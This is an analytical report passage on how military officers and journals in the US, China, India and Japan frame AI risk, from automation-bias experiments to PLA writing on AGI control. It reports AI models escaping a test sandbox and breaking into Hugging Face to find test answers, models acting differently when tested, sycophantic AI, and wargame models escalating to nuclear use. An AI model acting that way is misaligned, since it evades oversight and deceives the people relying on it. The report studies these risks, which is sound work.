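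Kahn and colleagues concluded that both groups resisted good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that whatever protected cadets from automation bias had not made them less averse to AI advice. The published counts are not good evidence for either claim.

### Was it the training?

Cadets scored much higher than the public on knowledge of AI, and West Point teaches all of them something about it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as a success for training (and mistakenly described the adviser as a chatbot). Kahn and colleagues wrote more cautiously that training appeared to make appropriate use more likely, but that they could not "definitively prove" it.

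Their caution is justified, because the groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were all at one selective American academy, and 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the public sample. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had made AI mistakes familiar to many students. They were also much better at the task, with 77 percent of their practice answers correct compared with the public's 52 percent, which is about chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The adjustment for practice scores should have corrected for some of this difference in skill, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

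Once Kahn and colleagues accounted for which group people belonged to, those with a stronger background in AI were no less likely to follow bad advice, which also gives a reason to doubt that knowledge of AI was responsible. Something else about West Point may have helped, such as practice at making decisions under pressure, or the academy may attract people who are harder to sway. Testing cadets before and after an AI course, with half taking it a term later, would give a much clearer answer.

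Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now," but he thought the result showed that training could reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants, other services and older officers.

The test was also too short to produce the complacency about reliable machines that worried Pfaff. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones. A cadet who has used an AI adviser for six months and found it nearly always right may behave very differently from one who first used it ten minutes ago. The test also did not cover errors of omission, such as an air defender missing an attack because the machine raised no alarm.

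### Israeli personnel and strike decisions

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study with a more realistic setting, was published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. It used a replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reported in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from AI than from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

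This seems to conflict with reports that Israeli officers approved targets from the Lavender system within about twenty seconds. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reprinted the study's abstract, wondered whether participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching, which is possible. But Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender were probably wrong, and attribute its use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an officer could follow the rules and still approve many bad strikes because the commander had accepted too low a level of confidence.

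Preferring a human analyst to AI also does not show that officers can catch AI errors, since they could approve fewer AI recommendations and still approve the wrong ones. More detailed information may help them choose better, but their renewed confidence does not show that it did. Shereshevsky stressed that this was a single study with clear limitations.

Even if officers are averse to AI, their aversion might not reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky imagined a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 80 percent of the human analysts' targets and only 40 percent of the AI's, they would approve 80 strikes a year with the human process and 7,300 with the AI system.

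### Trust based on a test

All of these experiments largely equate good judgment with calibration, which means trusting a system as much as its performance warrants. Calibration works only if a system's error rate in tests carries over to the battlefield. A system that behaved well only in tests could score 97 percent, satisfy the officer who wanted precision above 95 percent, and still pursue a different goal on a mission.

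The West Point experiment is a small example of this difficulty. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers with extensive testing as for those still in training. Kahn and colleagues saw this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it would be sensible. But in the experiment, the extensively tested advisers were wrong just as often as the others. The cadets could not have known this, because their only evidence was an assurance that the testing had been done.

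An officer judging a system that might behave differently when tested would have to ask how the engineers ran the tests. The officer would need to know whether the system could detect that it was being tested, and whether anyone compared its behavior when there were signs that nobody was checking. People who are familiar with error rates may not think to ask these questions.

Neither Lushenko nor Kahn and colleagues describe asking about misalignment, AGI or loss of control. Of the seven statements about AI that Kahn and colleagues put to cadets, the closest was "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous." The share of cadets who agreed exceeded the share who disagreed by 36 percentage points, compared with 16 points among the public. Cadets were also much less likely to find AI "sinister." But a cadet who agreed that AI is dangerous could have been thinking of enemy drones, a faulty targeting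 system or a superintelligence.

For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. They asked whether advanced AI could independently run limited operations, including giving orders to soldiers. Many officers insisted that people must keep the final say, though some thought AI could command other machines. The question was about authority that people choose to give AI, so an officer could object without having considered that AI might take authority it wasn't given. Turunen and Keinonen wrote in their conclusions that AI systems can alter themselves in ways that "no longer comply with the given rules," but they had not asked the officers about this.

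Researchers could easily fill this gap by adding a tenth feature to Lushenko's survey, such as whether the system had ever delayed obeying an order to shut down, or whether it behaved the same way when engineers disguised a test as a real mission. If that feature changed officers' ratings less than a modest improvement in precision did, their instructors would have good reason to cover such behavior next.

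Lushenko had already included this idea in 2023, when he described trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected "in pursuit of shared goals." The definition in the 2026 article keeps reliability but omits shared goals, and officers were not asked in either experiment whether they thought the machine shared their goals.

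## How do Chinese and other non-US military journals frame AI risk?

Rong and Hu (2025), two scholars at China's National Defense University, asked whether people could control an AI more capable than themselves and wrote that AI must be "aligned" to human values. Their article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, appeared in the Chinese military's official newspaper on January 21, 2025. Eleven weeks later, the US Air Force published its doctrine note on AI, which discussed the possibility of a system pursuing the wrong goal only in an appendix.

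PLA Daily, founded in 1956, is the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Most of its readers are serving personnel, and its editors check articles against the positions of the military and the Communist Party. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng work at the university's College of Joint Operations. The university trains the PLA's most senior commanders and answers directly to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. By 2020, his audio course on the science of war had been played more than 33 million times on the PLA's education platform.

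The article ran in a regular column on "intelligentized warfare," the PLA's term for warfare shaped by AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organization RAND, explains that Chinese planners divide military modernization into three stages. Mechanization supplies modern weapons, informatization connects them and digitizes their data, and intelligentization uses AI to manage the data and speed up decisions. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (Iida, 2020), from Japan's defense research institute, reports that PLA authors in the early debate expected commanders and AI to make decisions together, while drones did most of the fighting and people moved back from the front.

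### Would AGI end war?

Rong and Hu thought AGI would speed up science and give swarms of autonomous weapons a large advantage in attack, rather than only make existing weapons smarter.

Rong and Hu then considered whether AGI might end war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will. If AGI gave both sides accurate estimates, the weaker one might concede without fighting. Rong and Hu accepted that AGI would reduce miscalculation, but they expected its opacity and people's inexperience with it to create an "artificial intelligence fog." A leader with a very precise forecast might also become overconfident and gamble on it.

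Rong and Hu's argument about attack and defense is more convincing. Suppose two countries have 100 missile launchers each, and AGI would let either one destroy 80 of the other's in a surprise attack. A government that waits may have to fight with 20 launchers against 100. Each side therefore has a reason to attack first, even if both know the other's strength exactly. The argument depends on AGI helping attackers more than defenders, which they asserted without much support. An AGI that was as good at hiding launchers as at destroying them would weaken the incentive.

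They also expected AGI to spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and thought some countries would probably send immature AGI weapons into battle.

### The authority to fire

Rong and Hu considered whether AGI could deter war, as nuclear weapons have, and saw a dilemma. AGI loses much of its deterrent effect if people keep the authority to fire, but giving it that authority means a machine decides who lives and dies. They did not choose between the two options. The Etzionis had described a similar temptation with weapons that nobody can recall.

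As a warning, they cited a wargame in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" from a neutral posture. They credited the study to Cornell University, which only hosts the website where it was posted. The researchers were from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution's wargaming program. All five models escalated, and some used nuclear weapons. The study appeared in 2024, so it is weak evidence about how current models would behave.

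Rong and Hu then asked whether people could supervise AGI once it surpassed them. They cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. The worry is reasonable, but the argument is incomplete, because generals usually manage to command scientists who are cleverer than they are. This works because the difference is small, the scientists mostly want the same things, and the army can dismiss them. An AGI might meet none of these conditions. Rong and Hu did not explain which condition matters most, and left the question open as "worthy of deep reflection."

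### What they meant by "aligned"

In the Chinese text, Rong and Hu put the word "aligned" in quotation marks, as they often did with borrowed terms. Most of the authorities they cited on AI were also foreign, including Hinton and the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. They had probably picked up the concern about control from the international debate, much as Sullivan had in 2017.

The article gave two reasons for keeping AI under human control: people train AI, so it will always have some bias, and people might misuse it in a moment of passion. The article's English translator found the second reason strange, and it is, because human control leaves AI in the hands of the people whose passions are the problem. Neither reason concerns AI acquiring a goal of its own.

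Rong and Hu came closer to describing that danger when they quoted Harari's remark that computers do not need killer robots, because they can get people to pull the trigger. But in their own version, the threat comes from people with "malicious intent" who use AGI to manipulate a country's will to fight.

They concluded by calling for more study and stronger oversight. Their top priorities were learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against a surprise attack by an enemy's AGI. Like Zweibelson a year later, they feared both AGI itself and a rival building it first, and their priorities focused more on the rival. They did not propose a test for alignment or explain what a commander should do with a useful system that failed one.

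### One term, two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which can also mean "general-purpose AI." A ministry that promotes it might want a machine as capable as a person, or only a chatbot that can do several office tasks. *Tongyong* is common in the second sense. For example, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* by Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua (China Military Online, 2026) calls AI a *tongyong* technology, meaning one with many uses.

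The ambiguity affects how foreigners judge China's plans. In October 2025 Matthew Johnson, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, argued that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. The translator of Rong and Hu's article objected that much of Johnson's evidence fits the general-purpose meaning better.

Rong and Hu's article spells out the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI." According to the notes in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, this signals that the subject is human-level AI rather than a useful office tool. The column's editor, Ye Chaoyang, used the Chinese term again in an afterword, where the translator rendered it as "general-purpose."

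The acronym is helpful but inconclusive evidence of what the term means. The article's introduction is better evidence, because it defines AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. But Rong and Hu also called large language models "a representative form of AGI," which would mean that AGI already existed in January 2025. Their passages on deepfakes and persuasion could easily describe that year's chatbots. The passage on control is clearer because, however the term is translated, it is about a day when AGI surpasses people.

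An independent translator produced the unofficial English text with AI assistance, edited it and posted it on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. It is reliable for the main argument, but conclusions based on a single phrase need checking against the Chinese.

### Fifty-nine articles about obstacles

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives much broader evidence of what Chinese officers think than a single newspaper article can. It reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on 59 that discuss obstacles to using it. Authors with PLA affiliations wrote 20 of the 59, defense industry researchers 16, and academics at other universities 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation.

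These authors hoped AI would help China catch up with the United States or overtake it. Most thought the United States was ahead, and many did not trust the AI then available. Authors from a naval academy wrote that the military still kept some data on paper, and others pointed out that China had not fought a war in more than four decades and so had little combat data for training AI. Bresnick grouped the concerns about trust into six categories.

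| Quality in doubt | A concern from the Chinese articles | Examples listed |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Algorithms that nobody can explain would be risky in nuclear command or early warning. | 8 |
| Predictability | Unpredictable systems will cause more accidents. | 4 |
| Reliability | Unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely. | 3 |
| Robustness and security | Doctored inputs can deceive a neural network. | 2 |
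| Controllability | People may be unable to control AI fully, which could endanger society. | 2 |
| Bias | Image recognition may be biased. | 1 |

The last column counts Bresnick's examples rather than articles, so it shows only roughly how common each concern was. Still, loss of control appears, and some authors argued that losing control of an AI system could cause a conflict to escalate.

In CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick reports that many Chinese experts fear "rapid, uncontrollable" escalation. "Uncontrollable" here describes the war rather than the machines. Each side's machines might work exactly as designed, and either government could still switch off its own if it noticed the escalation in time.

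The emphasis on escalation partly reflects Bresnick's search terms, which paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with words such as "deterrence," "nuclear weapons," "strategic stability" and "weapon." An article about planning software that misled its users might not have appeared. The sample also ends in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT. The articles described AI as "weak" and unable to reason on its own, which is no longer a fair description.

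### What RAND did not find

Wang and colleagues reviewed a later period, from January 2024 to July 2025, using more than 100 articles from 16 journals and from news media, along with statements by senior officers. PLA authors worried about hallucinations, hidden backdoors and "information cocoons," in which an AI system steers a commander away from other explanations. But Wang and colleagues found little attention to "uncontrolled AI agency" and relatively little to escalation, a prominent concern in Bresnick's sample.

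The two studies may differ because they used different sources, which is a simpler explanation than PLA authors losing interest in escalation between 2022 and 2024. Most of the 16 journals are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*. An engineer writing about how a drone recognizes small targets has little reason to discuss whether AI might escape human control, and an American engineer would probably not discuss it either. Many of the journals also do not put full texts online, so Wang and colleagues sometimes had only an abstract, which would leave out a paragraph of doubts.

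Their count for PLA Daily is more informative because the newspaper has room for broader subjects. It published one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains, or 19 to 38 over the period. Rong and Hu's article appeared in the same months and was clearly unusual.

Wang and colleagues also found no articles on making military AI "politically reliable," although civilian regulators had issued several rules on what AI may generate. They suggested that the PLA may simply assume its systems will follow the party's line. If so, Chinese engineers are aiming for both accuracy and political reliability, which can conflict. A planning system that never predicts the failure of an operation the leadership favors would be politically reliable, but its advice would be dangerous.

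### Was there a follow-up?

Rong and Hu's translator wrote, apparently in spring 2026, that their discussion of AGI as a potentially uncontrollable technology "did not generate a visible follow-on." PLA authors had turned to practical matters such as procurement and using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some later articles fit that description. China Military Online's *把握军事智能体建设规律* is about how to build military AI agents. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), on trends in intelligentization, opens with Friedrich Engels's observation that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

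However, official and military outlets mentioned loss of control repeatedly in 2026. On March 11, a journalist asked Jiang Bin, the spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of companies' AI. Jiang criticized letting algorithms hold the power of life and death. The ministry published his remarks as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, and the English heading includes a warning of "technological runaway." In this account, the danger comes from the US government giving machines too much authority.

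In July, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, according to Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控*. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Shao, Zhou and Tang (2026) added in *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* that without reins the horse might turn wild and escape its rider. The state news agency Xinhua published both commentaries, and the PLA's website reprinted them. Twelve days after the speech, Wen and Yang used the same comparison in PLA Daily. They listed discriminatory algorithms, poisoned data and deepfakes as the threats, and called for a dedicated AI law, automated monitoring and ethical limits built into the technology.

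In September, Xie (2026) of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences warned in *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* that autonomous systems that get out of control could escalate a conflict. Xie was previewing the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, and reported a consensus at earlier meetings that technology must stay under human control.

It is hard to tell how much Xie meant by this. The Chinese word for loss of control is *shikong* (失控). *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary from Tsinghua University's CISS in Beijing, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. According to the glossary, the word ordinarily can mean that a thing stops working according to the rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to direct it. A drone that crashes because of a software fault and a drone that evades a recall order could both be *shikong*.

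The translator was therefore right about AGI. Neither Xie nor Wen and Yang considered whether a more capable system might resist its commanders, the possibility behind Rong and Hu's question. But PLA outlets kept discussing loss of control. They printed the phrase more often after Xi used it, but with a less specific meaning.

### An AI that agrees with the general

The 2026 warning closest to misalignment is about AI sycophancy. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reported that PLA Daily had called for action against the "severe threat" of AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. Suppose a brigade commander is convinced the enemy will attack from the north and asks an AI system to assess 30 scouting reports. A sycophantic system might emphasize the eight that support the commander's view and play down the other 22.

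People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to please rather than inform. Any staff officer will recognize this form of misalignment, and American faculty had seen it when chatbots changed their answers under questioning. The problem may be worse in an army where subordinates already hesitate to contradict a superior, because the commander would hear his or her own opinion repeated by both the staff and the model.

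PLA Daily has also long maintained that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubted that the newspaper could hold this position much longer. AI has already begun to replace commanders in exercises. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defense research institute IDSA, describes a "Virtual AI Commander" that plays a senior Chinese commander. Officers submit their plans to it and ask for a decision. The system belongs to the College of Joint Operations, where Rong and Hu work.

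### India and Japan

The Indian paper lists ten limitations of generative AI for military use, including hallucination, opacity, outdated data and hidden malicious instructions. The tenth is "difficult-to-predict escalatory behaviour" in wargames, and the source appears to be a summary of the experiment that Rong and Hu credited to Cornell. Rong and Hu used the experiment to ask whether a machine should have the authority to fire, while IDSA used it to question whether a machine's advice is reliable.

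The list omits misalignment and loss of control. This matters because the paper recommends that armed forces work with technology companies rather than build their own models, and an army that buys a finished model also acquires whatever tendencies the company's training gave it. A buyer who relied on the list would check for leaks and errors but not for goals the model learned in training.

Japanese officers have approached the subject through China. Takagi (2025) wrote *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* for the American *Joint Force Quarterly* while heading the defense policy section of Japan's Joint Staff. If the PLA does expect too much of AI, it might field systems before they are ready, which is the outcome Rong and Hu feared from immature AGI.

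Two authors cannot represent their countries' armed forces. The studies by Bresnick and by Wang and colleagues cover only China, so they provide no basis for estimating how often Russia's journal *Military Thought* or the British, Australian and Canadian service journals discuss loss of control.

### Reading a controlled press

Because political review is part of PLA Daily's job, an article there shows that the editors considered its subject acceptable. Readers can infer less from an officer's opinion in an American war college journal. Publication in PLA Daily does not show that the Central Military Commission shares the writers' concern. Rong and Hu also phrase their most sensitive point as a question, so neither they nor the newspaper is committed to an answer.

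The PLA journals' silence on uncontrolled AI is even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggested that PLA authors might lack interest in the subject, underestimate it, discuss it only in classified or internal journals, or leave it to civilian specialists. A general ban seems unlikely, because civilians discuss the subject openly. In January 2026 the party's main newspaper, People's Daily, ran a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing (Peng and Zeng, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described. Officers may still avoid the subject, however, because an officer who doubts the army's AI is criticizing the army.

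Bresnick tried to allow for that pressure by treating recommendations as indirect admissions of problems. If an author urged the PLA to build better test ranges, Bresnick inferred that the existing ones were inadequate. This is sensible when open criticism can damage a career, but it may exaggerate the problems, because authors everywhere recommend improvements to things that already work.

Jiang was answering a question about the United States, and the ministry published the heading in English, so the statement was partly a message to foreigners. Chinese-language journal articles are better evidence of what specialists believe, because their readers are fellow specialists who would notice a false claim. English-speaking readers mainly see what translators choose, and one chose Rong and Hu's article because so few others resembled it.

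Wang and colleagues recommend watching the PLA's contracts for signs of its progress with AI. Contracts could also show, better than another article would, whether anyone in the PLA has turned Rong and Hu's question into a requirement. An example would be a contract that required a supplier to prove that its agent obeys an order to stop, even when stopping would mean failing the mission.

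## What explains which AI risks get attention?

Military authors in the United States and China have written a great deal about enemy AI, faulty AI and commanders who trust AI too much, but far less about AI that pursues a goal of its own. Several explanations could account for this, and each predicts a different pattern in what officers wrote. Nobody has counted the articles systematically, so the evidence is more useful for identifying weak explanations than for proving a strong one.

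### Too far away to matter

If officers ignored loss of control because it seemed remote, their interest should have grown as AI improved. Their forecasts did change. In 2023 Zweibelson thought superintelligence was decades or centuries away, and by 2026 he expected AGI within ten years. Lacey wrote in Small Wars Journal that AGI for warfighting, or something very close to it, "may arrive before Christmas."

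But Lacey hardly discussed losing control of AI. Sullivan centered a 2017 essay on that danger, but was writing about much weaker AI. In the 2023 companion article, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson deliberately looked past the wars of the next decade to dangers that might be a century away.

Believing that AGI is close can also lead people to hurry. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) sorted security analysts into those who think AGI is imminent, those who expect AI to spread slowly from one sector to the next, and those reminded of the dot-com bubble. Webster wrote that if the first group is right, the United States should go all-out to acquire AGI. The belief that AGI is far off explains why Pritchard and Echevarria set the subject aside, since both gave it as a reason, but it cannot explain Lacey's position.

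### Habits from past wars

Zweibelson blamed the neglect of some AI risks on how military organizations think. He drew on the organization theorist Haridimos Tsoukas, who argued that organizations sort the world into categories built from past experience, and that these categories change more slowly than the world does. Zweibelson thought armed forces were especially prone to this because their planners break a problem into parts, assume the parts will behave predictably, and look for the best solution. When planners encounter a new theory, they adopt its vocabulary but leave out whatever conflicts with existing doctrine. They therefore treat a new technology as a better means to a familiar end. An AI system that acquired ends of its own would not fit any of their categories.

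His historical examples are only partly helpful. A month before German tanks entered Poland in 1939, the US Army was still arguing for horse cavalry, and many naval officers opposed replacing battleships with aircraft carriers. Those officers were slow to accept a new weapon, whereas today's Pentagon is buying AI as fast as it can. A closer parallel is the 1920s, when navies used their carriers largely to scout and spot for battleships. They accepted the technology without changing their idea of a sea battle.

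If Zweibelson is right, we would expect authors to describe even very new systems in old terms, and they do. Lacey, who accused other analysts of preparing for the last war with slightly more drones, described AGI in terms of commander's intent and the OODA loop, which dates from the Cold War, and quoted a historian who compared modern ground troops to Roman legions. Zweibelson complained in 2026 that most theorists still treat AI as a change in how people fight rather than in what war is. The PLA Daily editor made the same distinction in a note above Rong and Hu's article (translated in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*), writing that technology has not changed war's violent nature.

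That article still asked whether people could control AGI, so old categories do not prevent anyone from raising the question. People outside the armed forces use these categories too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on nuclear arms control, partly because people in AI already share intuitions about deterrence. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* traces Washington's civilian AGI strategy to the races for the atomic bomb and space.

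Almost everyone explains new things by comparing them with old ones, so finding old terms in military journals is weak support for Zweibelson's argument. A better test would be whether the writers who rely most on familiar concepts are also the least likely to mention loss of control. Nobody has run this test, and the result might be the opposite, because several officers came close to the alignment problem by thinking about how subordinates follow a commander's intent under mission command.

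### An unexamined philosophy of AI

An article in Military Strategy Magazine, probably from the second half of 2023, proposes that strategists hold a philosophy of AI without knowing it. They assume engineers can reproduce biological intelligence on silicon, so they expect machines to gain abilities that only people and animals have had, and they plan future forces around those abilities. Its examples include General Mark Milley's prediction that roughly a third of the most advanced militaries would be robotic within 10 to 15 years, and Japan's plan to replace its attack and observation helicopters with uncrewed aircraft.

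The assumption might be false. The article relies on the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop, who argued in 2021 that computation can never produce understanding. Bishop drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese. People outside think he understands the language, but he doesn't, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Bishop concluded that without understanding, AI will keep making absurd mistakes however much engineers improve it. An image-recognition system identified an apple as an iPod because somebody had stuck an "iPod" label on it. Marines got past a Pentagon detection system by doing somersaults and hiding under cardboard boxes.

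The article takes no position on whether Bishop is right and argues only that strategists should consider the possibility. If he is, an air force that gives up pilots because it expects software to keep improving may find that the last few errors never go away.

That is a reasonable warning, but Searle's argument would not set the limit on what AI can do that Bishop needs. The man in the room gives perfect answers even if he understands nothing, and a machine could likewise plan a campaign or resist shutdown without understanding either. Bishop also expected AI to remain unable to carry knowledge from one field to another, but by 2026 the same models were writing software, proving theorems and drafting staff papers.

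The argument does not explain the neglect of misalignment, because strategists who assume that machines can match human intelligence should worry more about controlling them. Lacey makes this assumption but does not worry about control, because he also assumes that a machine can become far more capable and still pursue only its commander's goals. The second assumption matters much more for control, and the magazine article does not examine it.

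### Laughter, and a human in charge

Zweibelson reported in 2023 that "killer robots get chuckles from the military audience," and that the audience then moves on to more immediate matters. Adam Cutler, a design chief at IBM, had been telling such audiences that fears of robot overlords were wildly overblown. By 2026, Zweibelson thought military audiences were laughing less.

His account draws on years of firsthand experience, but it is one man's impression. Officers also use science fiction imagery, which we would expect them to avoid if the association with science fiction kept them off the subject. Sullivan cited *Westworld*, Eliason printed a picture of HAL, and Zweibelson wrote two short stories. Fiction may make the danger easy to mention but hard to take seriously. A war college could test this by giving half a class a memo about a rogue AI and the other half an otherwise identical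 memo about a logistics program that ignores a stop order, then asking both groups how much testing they would require.

Another possibility is that officers assume a person will stay in command. Zweibelson noticed that even the term "human-machine teaming" puts the human first. If so, we would expect authors to concentrate on failures that an alert person could correct, and the texts fit that expectation well. Ringquist and Thompson relied on someone to step in, White relied on an override, and the Pentagon's "governable" principle relies on an off switch.

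However, Lacey took people out of the loop altogether and still did not worry about control. He and the more cautious authors instead share a belief that the machine will obey. Ringquist and Thompson expect it to obey the person who intervenes, while Lacey expects it to obey the document it received before the war. This expectation fits more of the texts than any particular view about where the human should be. It is also natural in officers, who have spent their careers commanding people and equipment that generally do what is ordered.

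### China, and the people who know

Rivalry with China seems to influence what authors recommend more than which dangers they mention. If it crowded out other dangers completely, the authors most worried about China would say the least about losing control of AI. Zweibelson is a clear counterexample, and so are Rong and Hu on the other side of the rivalry.

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another American company. Two articles drew different policy lessons from the incident. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, emphasized that safety controls on the commercial AI services Hugging Face tried had blocked its investigators' work, so they used a Chinese model instead. Ondrejka proposed giving American defenders better access to powerful AI. The National Interest's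 *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026) cited the same escape as a reason for stronger federal oversight of AI companies.

Ondrejka had a good point, because a security team needs tools that work during an attack. Better access would help with the next intrusion, but it wouldn't make the next model less likely to escape. The pressure to hurry also depends on how much AGI would help in a war. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) thought AGI would probably give military advantages to the country that develops it.

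Expertise may matter as much as rivalry. Zweibelson observed that private industry now leads in military technology, which governments used to control. If officers neglect misalignment because the specialists work elsewhere, the subject should reach military readers from outside, and it generally has. Zeskind found it in a book for general readers, Rong and Hu quoted foreign scientists, and the longest recent treatment for a defense audience came from a think tank. But most alignment research is free to read online, so distance from the laboratories can't fully explain the neglect, and officers also need a reason to read the research.

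When officers do write about dependence on AI companies, they often use "control" to refer to a supplier's power over the system, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Dees (2026), for example, argued in *A retired general's warning* that America cannot fight an AI arms race with technology it does not control.

### The case for the near term

Officers may also be right to focus on the systems their units will use this year, since they answer for those systems, which can already kill the wrong people. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, a software platform that combines intelligence and recommends targets. One strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

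The Pentagon has not released its findings. O'Connor cited media reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The article explained that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it has already identified. Even a search of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school. Whichever account is correct, an officer trained to question old target data might have prevented the strike, but a seminar on superintelligence would not have helped.

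Speed makes such errors harder to catch. Lacey credited Maven with making targeting five times faster and Anthropic's Claude with making it another ten times faster. If the time for checking shrank in proportion, an hour's review would take 72 seconds. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up that kind of error. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so companies don't supply them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early AI-assisted targeting in Somalia, before the technology was used in Iran, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

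Attention to ordinary failures also produces practical results. CNAS recounts how a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991. In 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Incidents like these drove decades of investment in testing, but misalignment has no comparable record of military deaths.

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, went further in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He put the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, arguing that computers have no stake in anything and so cannot supply the judgment that guides a war. He also thought companies and defense contractors profit from both hopes and fears about AGI. Talk of catastrophic cyberattacks had similarly drawn attention away from everyday espionage. Lindsay would rather officers worried about excessive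 faith in automation, long wars that AI fails to win, and colleagues who can no longer think without it. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) complained that nobody has defined the term clearly.

With classroom time as scarce as Ward described, a college could also reasonably leave the distant dangers to AI companies and Congress. A colonel cannot change how a company trains its models, but the company can, and Congress can regulate it. The Pentagon may not be able to leave those dangers entirely to others. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness* reported in December 2025 that a defense bill would give the Pentagon a committee on AGI preparedness.

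CNAS (2025) replied that uncertainty about AGI does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions. That argument justifies some preparation but not much classroom time. A better reply is that Lindsay argued against a single system that surpasses people at everything, but people can lose control of a far less capable system.

### When the near-term system is an agent

CNAS (2026) describes how OpenAI gave two models a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment without internet access. Instead of solving the test, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Their goal was trivial, and nobody had attacked them. *Sovereign Agents*, a CNAS report by Ben Hayum, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that agents had escaped containment in such tests.

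Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that militaries will adopt such agents within a few years for logistics, maintenance and offensive cyber operations. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven was already generating courses of action for strike units in that war. The White House wants national security staff to have the most capable models "without delay."

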